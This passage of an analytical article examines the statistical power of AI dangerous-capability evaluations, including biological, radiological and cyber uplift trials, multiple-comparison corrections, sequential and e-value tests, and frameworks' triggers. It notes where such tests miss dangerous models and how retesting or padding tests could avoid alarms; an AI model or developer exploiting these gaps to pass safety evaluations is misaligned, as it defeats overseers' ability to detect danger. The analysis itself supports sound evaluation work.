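- The control group wrote a plan on day 1 with ordinary internet access and then stopped.
- The treatment group wrote a plan on day 1 with the model and then stopped.

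This let the researchers estimate "generative uplift", which is help with writing a new plan, and "revisionist uplift", which is help with improving an existing one. For generative uplift, they compared the treatment group's plans with all the plans people wrote without the model on day 1. For revisionist uplift, they compared the two versions of each crossover participant's plan.

At least two technical and two operational experts graded each plan on qualities such as accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. They did not know whether participants had used the model, and staff removed remarks that would have revealed this. If the experts differed by 3 or more points on an 11-point scale, or by 30 or more percentage points on a likelihood estimate, another expert joined them.

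Under the main criterion, the model provides "material uplift" in a domain if at least one metric meets both of these conditions, for new plans and for revised plans alike:

- The improvement is statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the significance level to allow for the number of comparisons.
- The improvement is at least 10% of the metric's range.

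Only the radiological domain met this criterion. Amazon then added training data aimed at the problem and updated its content moderation. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested with the same framework.

Gupta and colleagues would declare overall uplift only if the model also exceeded several supporting thresholds. Two of these didn't affect the outcome because the model exceeded both. In every domain, experts rated the instruction behind at least 19% of the model-assisted plans as expert-level, above the 10% threshold. At least 96% of the plans involved technical instruction from the model, above the 70% threshold.

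Another supporting threshold compares the experts' average estimate of a plan's chance of success with the record of real plots. For one of the radiological estimates, the threshold was 7%, because three of 42 known plots had got that far, and the average estimate was 23%. Three cases are very few, but the estimate is still above the 95% confidence interval for the historical rate, which ends at about 19%. A larger problem is that the historical rate describes real plots, while the experts were judging written plans. The comparison also leaves out the control group, so it measures how good the plans were, not how much the model improved them.

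### What the joint conditions do to power

Requiring several conditions at once makes false alarms rarer but detection less likely. If two independent tests each have a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, both will flag a safe model only 0.25% of the time, but both will flag a dangerous one only 64% of the time.

Because the observed improvement must reach 10% of the range, a comparison will miss a true improvement of exactly that size, the smallest that counts, about half the time, no matter how many people take part. For example, if grades run from 0 to 10 and the model improves plans by exactly 1 point, chance will put the observed improvement below 1 point in about half of comparisons.

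For a rough idea of the whole rule, suppose that grades have a standard deviation of 2 points, that each group has 45 people, and that the two versions of a person's plan have a correlation of 0.5. Without the Bonferroni correction, which would lower the power further, one metric behaves like this:

| True improvement | Chance that new and revised plans both meet the conditions |
|---|---|
| 0 points | less than 0.01% |
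| 1 point | 28% |
| 1.4 points | 80% |
| 1.5 points | 87% |
| 1 point or more for new plans, 0 for revised plans | less than 0.1% |

The false-alarm rate is far below the nominal 5%, and the rule misses a model with the smallest uplift of concern 72% of the time. A domain has many metrics, so at least one is more likely to pass, but the metrics measure the same plans, so when one misses the uplift, the others will tend to miss it too.

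The last row is a bigger concern because a model could greatly improve new plans without triggering the alarm if it doesn't also improve existing ones. Gupta and colleagues found that the two kinds of uplift can diverge, with significant changes in opposite directions in at least one domain. I see no reason for a developer to worry only when a model provides both. If either is dangerous, the developer could split the false-alarm rate between the two comparisons, as in the ten-skill example.

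The comparison for revised plans also has no control for extra time. The crossover group had up to six hours on day 1 and another four on day 2, and no group revised its plans without the model, so better plans on day 2 might come from the extra time. This could cause false alarms that the 5% level doesn't account for, although the requirement for new plans gives some protection.

### Does the radiological result meet the rule?

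The written results don't establish that the rule was met in the radiological domain. Gupta and colleagues report "significant generative uplift" on technical metrics but don't describe significant revisionist uplift, which the rule also requires. They likewise recommend investigating why the model provided generative uplift.

On average, technical experts gave new radiological plans written with the model a 28% chance of reaching the delivery stage, and revised plans 17%. Operational experts gave them 21% and 28%, respectively. These averages don't include the control plans, so they aren't conclusive, but they raise further doubts by suggesting that the technical benefit was mostly in new plans.

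Amazon may have applied the rule correctly and described the result incompletely, or it may have acted on generative uplift alone. Acting on generative uplift alone would be a reasonable precaution, but it would not be the paper's rule, so the rule's error rates would not apply. A developer could prevent this confusion by publishing both effects, with their confidence intervals, for every metric that counts towards the decision.

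The retest is weaker evidence than it appears. In the example above, if the true improvement on a metric was exactly 1 point, an unchanged model would have fallen short on that metric 72% of the time. Gupta and colleagues describe the radiological result as "slightly above" the threshold, so some of the later fall could be due to chance. They don't report the retest's sample size or scores. To show that the mitigation worked, Amazon would need a clearance test with an upper confidence bound on the remaining uplift.

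### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Written plans are a poor guide to whether people can carry them out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested novices in a laboratory, using harmless materials. The trial randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading language models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

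Hong and colleagues preregistered completion of three core laboratory tasks as the main endpoint. Staff assessed the samples without knowing who had used a model, and people who dropped out counted as failures. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The trial was large enough to detect the effect its designers expected. They had assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, which would have given 90% power with about 75 people per arm. Outside forecasters expected novices to succeed less often, but they also expected a large effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were 12% without models and 27% with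 them, rates that would have given the trial roughly 70% power.

The actual success rates were much lower, and so few successes provide little information. Hong and colleagues had planned to use a normal approximation, which is unreliable for such small counts, so they switched to Fisher's exact test before seeing which group was which. It takes the total number of successes as given and calculates how often chance alone would put so many of them in one group. With five successes in the control group, the test would have raised an alarm only if the model group had at least 13.

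| Success rate with models | Multiple of the 6.6% baseline | Power, normal approximation | Power, Fisher's exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.2% | 2 | 40% | 29% |
| 19.7% | 3 | 80% | 73% |

The exact test has less power because its false-alarm rate, like the hacking test's, stays below the allowed maximum. When both groups have a true success rate of 6.6%, its false-alarm rate is only about 2%. The test reaches 80% power when models raise the success rate to about 21%.

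Hong and colleagues give somewhat higher figures, 36% power for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio compares successes per failure, so an odds ratio of 3 here means a success rate of 17.4%, slightly less than triple the baseline. By either set of calculations, the trial would probably have missed a doubling. Researchers would need about 280 people per arm to detect a doubling with 80% power at this baseline.

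The result still rules out some large effects. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which excludes a fivefold improvement, the example Vaccaro and colleagues use for the smallest uplift of concern. The result doesn't exclude a doubling, which may already be worrying, because even the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 2.2.

### The estimate of a 1.4-fold effect

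Hong and colleagues also looked for smaller effects by combining all five tasks in the study, including basic and analytical tasks outside the main endpoint. Their Bayesian model assumes that the effects on different tasks are related and that some participants are generally more skilled than others. For a typical new task of this kind, it estimates that AI models multiply the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval's upper limit matches the main endpoint's by coincidence. Under the model, the probability that the effect is positive is 85.5%.

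This is some evidence of uplift, but it would not raise an alarm at a 5% level, since the statistical model gives a 14.5% probability that the effect is zero or negative. The researchers also chose this analysis after low success rates had weakened the planned one. Five tasks provide little information about how much the effect varies between tasks, so the interval for a new task depends partly on the statistical model's assumptions.

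An effect of this size would be very hard to confirm using the original endpoint, because detecting a rise from 6.6% to 9.2% with 80% power would take nearly 1,400 people per arm.

More detailed endpoints can add statistical power, as with the milestones in the simulated network attack. People with models had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but again the steps aren't independent. On the cell culture task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and the model group succeeded about six days earlier. The one-sided p-value for the difference in success was 0.059. It fell to 0.025 when the researchers counted only people who attended regularly, but that restriction weakens the protection against bias that random assignment provides. The researchers also tested four individual tasks without correcting for the number of tests.

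Before the next trial, a developer could choose progress through the steps as the main endpoint. It would then need experts to judge how much progress is dangerous, because someone who gets stuck at step 20 instead of step 10 has learned something but may still be unable to cause harm.

### Other trials

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on tasks done at a computer. The 57 novices had up to 13 hours for some tasks, and access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats this description. But the interval is for an odds ratio, and an odds ratio of 4.16 raises a 5% accuracy to about 18%, which is 3.6 times as high.

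The lower limit is well above 1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result, but the design has other weaknesses. Ten of the participants alternated between working with and without models in a fixed order and answered many questions each, so their answers aren't independent. A few participants also found some of the questions posted online.

Anthropic's 2025 trials had only eight to ten people per group. Gupta and colleagues list their results as a 2.53-fold improvement with Claude Opus 4 and a 1.70-fold improvement with Claude Sonnet 4, without any statistical test. If scores in each group had a standard deviation of 60% of the group's average, and each group had ten people, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.5 to 4.3 for Opus 4 and from about 1.0 to 2.9 for Sonnet 4. With that much overlap, the trials could not have shown that one model provided more uplift than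 the other.

According to Zhang and colleagues, these trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Opus 4. That could be a sensible use of weak evidence if the developer would rather be cautious than wait. But *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), warns that such a trial may have limited value if outsiders can't examine its methods.

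The smallest laboratory study had five people per group. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked Los Alamos National Laboratory staff who had no laboratory experience to complete a common procedure with harmless bacteria. Three people with ChatGPT completed it on the first attempt, compared with one who had only the internet. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. A final chemical analysis confirmed the intended product for three people with ChatGPT and two without. The apparent effect was therefore two people on the first attempt, but one person after the second attempt and in the chemical analysis.

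If the true success rates were 60% and 20%, Fisher's test would detect the difference only 14% of the time with groups this small. Even if ChatGPT made success certain, the power would be only 74%.

RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports a trial run between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants of different skill levels, half of whom had access to AI tools. RAND found limited evidence of uplift.

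The last column of the table assumes 80% power and a one-sided false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Trial | People | Endpoint | Result | Minimum detectable uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues (Amazon) | 120 to 139 per domain | Expert grades for written plans | One of four domains met the criterion | 0.44 to 0.50 standard deviations for new plans, before the correction and joint conditions |
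| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Completing three laboratory tasks | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without | A rise from 6.6% to about 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Correct answers on computer tasks | Over 17% with models, about 5% without | Depends on how similar each person's answers are |
| Anthropic's 2025 trials | 8 to 10 per condition | Performance on acquisition and planning tasks | 2.53-fold and 1.70-fold improvements | 1.1 to 1.2 standard deviations |
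| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | Completing a laboratory procedure on the first attempt | 3 of 5 with ChatGPT, 1 of 5 without | None, if 20% succeed without AI |
| RAND | 157 | Cybersecurity challenges | Limited evidence of uplift | 0.40 standard deviations, if all skill levels are combined |

Earlier studies had similar limits. Among those Gupta and colleagues list from 2024 are a RAND exercise with 15 teams that found no significant uplift and an OpenAI trial with 50 experts and 50 students that found at most mild uplift. If OpenAI split the experts and the students evenly between treatment and control, the minimum detectable uplift within each group was about 0.7 standard deviations.

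Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for uplift studies because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation, the outcomes are hard to measure, and nobody currently needs a single go or no-go answer from such a study. They would rather collect detailed observations of how people use AI and where they fail. I agree that a ten-person study should be descriptive. But Amazon used its trial to decide whether a model needed more mitigation, and such a decision can be wrong whether or not the developer states an error rate.

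They recommend testing a procedure that almost nobody can complete without AI, which could improve statistical power. If the control group in a trial of Hong and colleagues' size had no successes, five successes in the group using models would be enough for an alarm. Such a trial would detect a rise in the success rate from 0% to 10% about 89% of the time, compared with roughly half the time for a rise from 6.6% to 16.6%. As with hard hacking tasks, success must still be possible with dangerous assistance.

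### How closely the endpoints resemble real harm

A trial's power is its ability to detect a change in its endpoint. A larger sample increases power but can't show whether that change would lead to harm.

Measured uplift depends heavily on whether the endpoint is a computer task or a laboratory task. Accuracy on computer tasks rose about 3.6-fold in Zhang and colleagues' study, while Hong and colleagues' interval excludes any increase above 2.62-fold in completing the core laboratory tasks. The two studies used many of the same models, so low power alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Reflections by one of the laboratory trial's researchers, published by METR (2026), describe a similar gap with benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear what this meant for novices in a laboratory.

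Even in computer-based tasks, the effect depends on what the control group has. Models improved accuracy on seven of Zhang and colleagues' eight benchmarks. On the eighth, participants received the key scientific paper in advance, and they scored 0.53 with models and 0.58 without. The researchers think the paper removed much of the work a model would have helped with. An attacker who already has such a paper might gain much less from the model than one who doesn't.

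Laboratory tasks come closer to real harm but leave a lot out. Hong and colleagues provided the building, equipment and materials, simplified some of the work, and tested the tasks separately. A real attacker would have to obtain everything and make all the steps work together. These omissions could make the trial overestimate what novices can do, but they could also hide uplift if models are particularly useful for the parts it left out.

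The participants may have used the models less effectively than a determined attacker would. They had four hours of training with language models, and 40% of those in the model group never uploaded an image for analysis. In the computer study, models working alone often did better than novices working with them. A trial measures the uplift its participants achieve, so here too weak elicitation can lead to underestimating the danger.

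Averages can also hide rare successes. If a model enables only one novice in 100 to do something dangerous, there is a 46% chance that a group of 77 contains no such person, and one additional success wouldn't make the result significant. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a group of about 100 to observe uplift that occurs about 1% of the time, when studying an attacker with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure. But a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including such a case. As with benchmark prompts, a 95% chance requires about 300. If one such person is enough for a disaster, the average success rate is the wrong endpoint, and researchers should examine individual successes closely.

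A trial's result can also become outdated within months. The laboratory trial ran in summer 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) presented an analysis of the trial's transcripts by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND. The analysis showed that the models had often given incorrect advice, so novices' lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

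The better advice weakens the case for applying the 2025 result to newer models, although this wasn't a new trial and doesn't prove that novices would succeed with that advice. If wrong advice caused many of the failures, a 2026 model might raise the success rate considerably. The original confidence interval can't rule this out because it applies only to the models that participants used.

Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that developers can run such trials for every release. They propose running a few large ones to find exactly where AI helps, then turning those points into benchmarks that developers can repeat cheaply. The laboratory transcripts would be a good source for such a benchmark, since they contain the questions novices asked and the mistakes that stopped them. Someone would still have to run another human trial to check that better scores on the benchmark lead to more success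 in the laboratory.

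## What happens when many capabilities and model versions are tested?

The chance of at least one false alarm rises with the number of tests. Suppose a developer tests four capabilities on each of five versions of a model and allows each of the 20 tests a false-alarm rate of 5%. If every version is acceptable and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. In the running example, where the cutoff of 16 has an actual false-alarm rate of 4.0%, the chance is 56%.

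### The Bonferroni correction

The simplest remedy, which Amazon used in its uplift trial, divides the allowed false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the allowed rate for each is 5%/20 = 0.25%. A model with an acceptable true success rate of 10% gets 19 or more successes 0.46% of the time and 20 or more 0.20% of the time, so the cutoff rises from 16 to 20. The power against a model with a true rate of 20% falls from 87% to 54%. Restoring the lost power would take about 190 attempts per test instead of 100.

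The correction works however the tests are related, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The Šidák correction requires independent tests. It would allow slightly more error per test, 0.256% here, which gives the same cutoff of 20. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) offers it for two detectors that run side by side, but acknowledges that it has not been proven valid for them.

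The developer also has to decide which tests to count together:

| Tests that share one 5% budget | Cutoff | Chance of a false alarm somewhere in 20 tests | Power at a true rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no correction) | 16 | 56% | 87% |
| The four tests of each version | 18 | 18% | 73% |
| All 20 tests | 20 | 4% | 54% |

The middle row seems most sensible, because a developer usually decides about one version at a time. With that choice, about one acceptable version in 25 would trigger a false alarm.

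This grouping, like the scoring rule, has to be settled before the developer sees any scores, because a score of 18 raises an alarm in a group of four tests but not in a group of 20. *Online Shift Detection* reports that seven of its eight main comparisons survived a correction, but the researchers concede that they chose the group of eight after seeing the results.

### Does strict correction hide real danger?

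Vaccaro and colleagues favor lenient corrections for multiple comparisons in uplift studies because a strict one, such as Bonferroni, may hide a real risk. They ask researchers to report both corrected and uncorrected p-values, along with full effect sizes and confidence intervals.

In the running example, a developer that tests only hacking catches a 20% model 87% of the time. If it adds 19 tests of unrelated skills and corrects for all of them, it catches the same model only 54% of the time, although the model is no less dangerous. A developer that wanted fewer alarms could therefore add harmless tasks to its tests. The drop in detection is smaller when a model is dangerous in several capabilities. If one version reaches 20% on all four capabilities and the results are independent, at least one score reaches even the cutoff of 20 about 96% of the time.

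Publishing both p-values is good practice, but it doesn't tell anyone which one triggers a pause. The developer still has to say so beforehand.

Medical researchers often avoid the problem by measuring fewer things. *Statistical Gems and Cautions From the Statistical Advisory Board*, a dental journal's advice to authors, recommends a single primary outcome for each trial. An AI developer still has to test both biology and hacking, but it could name one main score for each capability instead of a dozen.

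Other corrections, such as the Simes test, lose less power. The Simes test sorts the p-values of m tests from smallest to largest and raises an alarm if, for any i, the i-th smallest is at most i × 5%/m. Suppose the four capabilities score 17, 17, 11 and 9. A score of 17 has a p-value of 2.1%, which is above the Bonferroni limit of 1.25%, so the Bonferroni correction raises no alarm. The Simes limit for the second-smallest p-value is 2 × 5%/4 = 2.5%, so the Simes test raises one. The developer can then conclude that at least one capability is above the acceptable rate, but can't tell which one.

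The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure uses the same limits and flags individual capabilities, in this case the two that scored 17. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. If every capability is acceptable, any alarm is false, so the chance of raising one is still at most 5%. Once some alarms are genuine, the procedure allows more false ones. With 20 tests, for example, it would flag five capabilities that each scored 18, but not a single capability with that score on its own.

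The appropriate error rate depends on what an alarm does. If each alarm sends a capability to a team for closer study, a queue in which about 5% of cases are false is workable. If a single alarm stops a release, the developer should care about the chance of even one false alarm.

Simes and Benjamini-Hochberg both assume that the tests are independent or positively related in a particular way. Scores of successive versions on the same tasks are usually related. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) points out that some corrections, such as Westfall-Young, use this relationship by resampling the data. In effect, they estimate how high the highest score tends to get by chance. If 20 tests always rose and fell together, they would need no correction, but Bonferroni would still divide the significance threshold by 20.

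### Why clearance needs no correction

A regulator may clear a model only if it passes the clearance test for every capability. Suppose the model is dangerous at hacking. To be cleared by mistake, it has to pass the hacking test, which happens at most 5% of the time, and requiring it to pass the other tests too cannot raise that chance. The chance of false clearance therefore stays at or below 5% whether the regulator tests four capabilities or forty.

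This makes acceptable models fail more often. If danger starts at a 20% success rate, a model with a true rate of 10% passes each test 88% of the time, but passes four independent tests only 59% of the time. If danger starts at 15%, the same model passes all four about 1% of the time.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive Bonferroni and Simes corrections for evaluations of several capabilities, but these suit a different claim. They apply when a developer publishes a separate statement that each capability is absent, because each statement can be wrong. For a model at 20% on all four capabilities, the developer would make at least one false statement 17% of the time, though the model would almost never pass all four tests.

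The argument also fails for repeated tries. A dangerous model that gets five independent chances to pass will pass at least once 21% of the time. A developer could get such chances by retesting the same model or by making trivial changes and calling the result a new version, so the regulator has to count every try.

### Stopping a test early

A developer that watches results come in will want to stop as soon as the answer looks clear, but an ordinary test's limit on false alarms doesn't hold if the developer does this. In a standard example with normally distributed noise, checking at five evenly spaced points with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% gives an actual rate of about 14%. If the tester checks after every observation and keeps testing indefinitely, a false alarm is certain to occur eventually, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid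 guarantees*.

Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1940s with the sequential probability ratio test. It uses the same likelihood ratio as the Neyman-Pearson lemma but updates it after every attempt. In the running example, the test works as follows:

1. The developer names the two rates, 10% and 20%, and the two errors it will accept. Here alpha is 5%, and beta, the chance of missing a 20% model, is also 5%.
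2. It computes an upper boundary, (1 − beta)/alpha = 19, and a lower boundary, beta/(1 − alpha) = 1/19.
3. The ratio starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 2, and each failure multiplies it by 8/9.
4. If the ratio reaches 19, the developer stops and raises an alarm. If it falls to 1/19, the developer stops and clears the model. Otherwise it runs another attempt.

Every sequence of results that crosses the upper boundary and raises an alarm is at least 19 times as probable for a 20% model as for a 10% model. The total probability of an alarm is therefore also at least 19 times as high for the 20% model. Since that probability can't exceed 1, a 10% model raises an alarm at most 1/19 of the time, or 5.3%. Accounting for the 20% models that the test misses lowers this limit to about 5%. The same argument in reverse gives the lower boundary.

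Suppose a model succeeds on attempts 4, 9, 12, 17, 21, 24, 28 and 30 and fails the rest:

| Attempts so far | Successes so far | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 21 | 5 | 4.9 |
| 28 | 7 | 10.8 |
| 29 | 7 | 9.6 |
| 30 | 8 | 19.2 |

The developer raises an alarm after 30 attempts. The quickest alarm takes five successes in a row, and the quickest clearance takes 25 failures in a row.

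On average, the test needs about 75 attempts for a 10% model and about 66 for a 20% model, while a test with a fixed number of attempts needs about 140 for the same error rates. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi claim savings of up to 40% when the capability is absent. In the running example, the saving for an acceptable model is about 46%, but this figure depends on the 10% and 20% rates and on the error rates allowed.

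The test takes longest when a model's true success rate lies between the two rates. At a true rate of about 14.5%, the ratio does not tend to rise or fall, and the test needs about 120 attempts on average. Roughly three in ten such tests run past 140 attempts. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten evaluations, also warns that comparing close models may use almost the whole benchmark. A developer should set a maximum number of attempts in advance and treat a test that reaches it as undecided.

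Early stopping reduces the number of attempts but may take longer. On AISI's harder network, 75 runs of GPT-6 Astra's median length would take more than four months if done one after another. A developer could instead run 20 at a time and check the ratio after each batch.

### What e-values allow

Wald's test guarantees both error rates only if the developer follows both stopping boundaries. A test based on an e-value doesn't need the lower one. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. According to *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024), statisticians have used such numbers for most of a century, but the name is only a few years old.

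The likelihood ratio in the running example is an e-value. Each attempt multiplies it by an average of 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1 for a 10% model, and by less than 1 for a model with a lower rate. The ratio is like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets at fair odds that the model is dangerous. If the model is acceptable, the gambler can't expect to make money, whatever the plan for when to quit, and the chance that the $1 ever grows to 1/alpha dollars is at most alpha. With an alpha of 5%, the developer may raise an alarm if the ratio ever reaches 20, even if it checks after every attempt, stops when funding runs out, or continues because the results are interesting. The ratio of 19.2 in the worked run above falls just short of that threshold.

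*Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2020) adds that e-values from successive experiments can be multiplied, even if the decision to run the second experiment depended on the first. This suits AI evaluations well because a borderline score often leads to a request for more runs, which an ordinary p-value doesn't allow for.

This flexibility reduces power. If the developer makes 100 attempts and checks the ratio only at the end, it needs 19 successes instead of 16, and the power against a model that succeeds 20% of the time falls from 87% to 64%. If it checks after every attempt, up to 100, the power is about 77%, because the ratio sometimes reaches 20 and then falls back below it. Raising the limit to about 130 attempts restores the power to 87%, and testing the same model would then take only about 63 attempts on average. Grünwald and colleagues found a similar result in experiments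 with the t-test, a standard comparison of averages. The e-value test needed more data in principle, but with early stopping it used about as much as the ordinary test.

Zhou and colleagues apply e-values to audits in which the auditor chooses each test case based on earlier results. Their method reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. They simultaneously test the claim that the system has no serious weak spot and the claim that this auditor's strategy will find one. Rejecting the second claim means only that the system passed this audit. It supports a general claim of robustness only if the auditor would eventually have found any weak spot that exists. The audits concern ordinary failures such as wrong answers, not dangerous capabilities.

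E-values also help when one search covers many hypotheses. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, had AI systems look for patterns in other models' behaviour. Between 40% and 95% of the patterns that existing methods reported were false. A version of Benjamini-Hochberg for e-values, called e-BH, reduced the false share to around the target of 10%, and its guarantee holds however the tests depend on one another. It also cut true discoveries by 36% on average for the same number of queries. Their own method, DISCO, recovers some of this loss by adjusting to the number of hypotheses the search tested, whereas plain e-BH needs that number fixed in advance.

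Basic e-BH can have much less power than Bonferroni when only one capability is dangerous. With 20 tests and a 5% limit, that capability needs an e-value of 400, which takes 22 successes in 100 attempts. The power against a model with a 20% success rate is 35%, compared with 54% for Bonferroni. If four capabilities are dangerous, each needs an e-value of only 100.

### Choosing alpha after seeing the data

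Under the ordinary rule, a developer has to fix alpha before the test. *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (Chugg, Lardy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a researcher who reports a result at the 1% level if the p-value is 1% and at the 5% level if it is 5%. If she would have accepted anything up to 10%, her real error rate is 10%.

A safety team may want to change alpha during a test because it learns that a pause would cost more than it thought, or because a score is so high that a 5% error rate seems to understate the evidence. With an e-value, the team can choose alpha after seeing the data. *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value* (Koning, 2023) shows that a p-value permits this exactly when it is the reciprocal of an e-value. An e-value of 100 would thus allow an alarm at the 1% level.

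However, the guarantee no longer limits the probability of a false alarm to the chosen level. In *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026), the exact guarantee is that the real error rate divided by the chosen level is at most 1 on average. An ordinary p-value does not provide this guarantee. Reporting the strictest of the 5%, 1% and 0.1% levels that it meets gives an average ratio of 2.7.

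Suppose a developer allows itself to spend $20 million on a response if the e-value reaches 20, and $100 million if it reaches 100. The cost is then never more than $1 million times the e-value. Since the e-value of an acceptable model averages at most 1, the developer's expected loss from false alarms is at most $1 million per test. The developer can therefore justify a more expensive response when the evidence is stronger, which the ordinary Neyman-Pearson rule doesn't allow. But the guarantee limits only the average loss, so an occasional false alarm could still be very expensive.

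The developer is free to choose alpha, but it still has to fix the bet for each attempt, such as 20% against 10%, before it sees that attempt's result.

### How late does the alarm come?

A false-alarm rate doesn't measure how long it takes to detect a dangerous model. Suppose danger starts at a true success rate of 15%, each new version is one percentage point better than the last, and the developer tests every version with 100 attempts. On average, about one dangerous version passes before the alarm with a cutoff of 16 successes, compared with about three with the Bonferroni cutoff of 20. The chance that the first four dangerous versions all pass rises from 2% to 37% with the higher cutoff.

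Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer an early formal treatment of this delay. They place danger on a single scale and let y be a model's true level. A "test sensitivity" function r(u) describes how good the available tests are at detecting danger of level u. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test detects. If the capability threshold is y\*, the probability that the tests fail to show that a model has crossed it is

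exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y\* to y.

The miss probability therefore shrinks as the model moves further past the threshold, but only if there are good tests in that range.

In their simulations, danger is measured from 0 to 10 and rises by 1 per time step, and the threshold is 5. They compare a strong set of tests with a weak set whose detection rate is a quarter as high. The strong set detects the crossing after 0.5 steps on average and the weak set after 1.5, and the weak set misses it just under 10% of the time. They then lower the detection rate to 0.1 above level 6, as if nobody had built tests for more severe dangers. With this change, the strong set misses the crossing about 10% of the time and the weak set 40%. These figures fit a detection rate of 0.5 for the weak set up to level 6, since exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)) is 41%. If the threshold is above the level where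 the detection rate falls, both sets miss more than 80% of crossings.

The average delay can be misleading. For the weak set, it fell from 1.5 to 1.27 steps when the tests got worse, because the average includes only the crossings that the tests detected. A developer that reports how quickly it detects dangerous models should also report how many it never detects.

Moving all the tests beyond the threshold doesn't solve the problem either, because evaluators then see little of models' progress towards it and have less time to prepare. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. They also simulate competition between developers that steadily cuts investment in new tests. In this simulation, the early tests stay accurate for a while, but the estimate falls far behind models' actual capabilities just after they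 pass the threshold.

The model assumes that tests never raise false alarms, so it can't show how much delay a lower false-alarm rate would cause. Bova and colleagues also say that r(u) is hard to infer from real evaluations, and their numbers are only illustrative. Their model assumes that a test that misses a given level of danger will keep missing it until someone changes the test. This is more pessimistic than the binomial calculation above, in which each version gives the developer a fresh chance to detect the capability, but it is probably more accurate for a capability that the evaluators don't know how to elicit.

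Testing more often would shorten the delay, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that developers can't run evaluations constantly in practice. They can also combine evidence across versions, but must do so carefully. If an acceptable version gets 10 successes in 100 attempts, its likelihood ratio ends at about 0.026. A developer that carried this number forward would need 39 times as much evidence against the next version as against a new model. Zhou and colleagues include e-processes (running e-values of the kind described above) that allow for a change partway through. It is simpler to start each new version at 1, but this loses the weak evidence that several slightly worrying versions provide together.

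## What triggers action under current safety frameworks and laws?

Safety frameworks describe levels of capability that call for action, but they mostly leave senior staff to decide whether a model has reached one. Of the seven sets of rules in the table below, only Amazon's has a stated significance level, and none has a stated detection power. A reader therefore can't calculate how often a rule would stop an acceptable model or let a dangerous one through.

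It is easier to tell whether a rule calls for action only on positive evidence of danger, like an alarm test, or whenever the developer can't rule danger out, like a clearance test.

### The rules side by side

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a voluntary policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026, but no new version appears to be public yet. Google has its *Frontier Safety Framework*, and Amazon has the rule from its uplift trial.

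The legal rules are the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Company frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for regulation in all three places, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI.

| Rule | What triggers action | Numbers stated | Who decides | What follows |
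|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A finding that a model, or the pace of research, has reached a threshold | Twice the baseline pace, for AI research only | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safeguards and a public risk report; delay in some competitive situations |
| OpenAI | A finding of "High" or "Critical" capability; in practice also a failure to rule it out | No test cutoff or error rate | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical |
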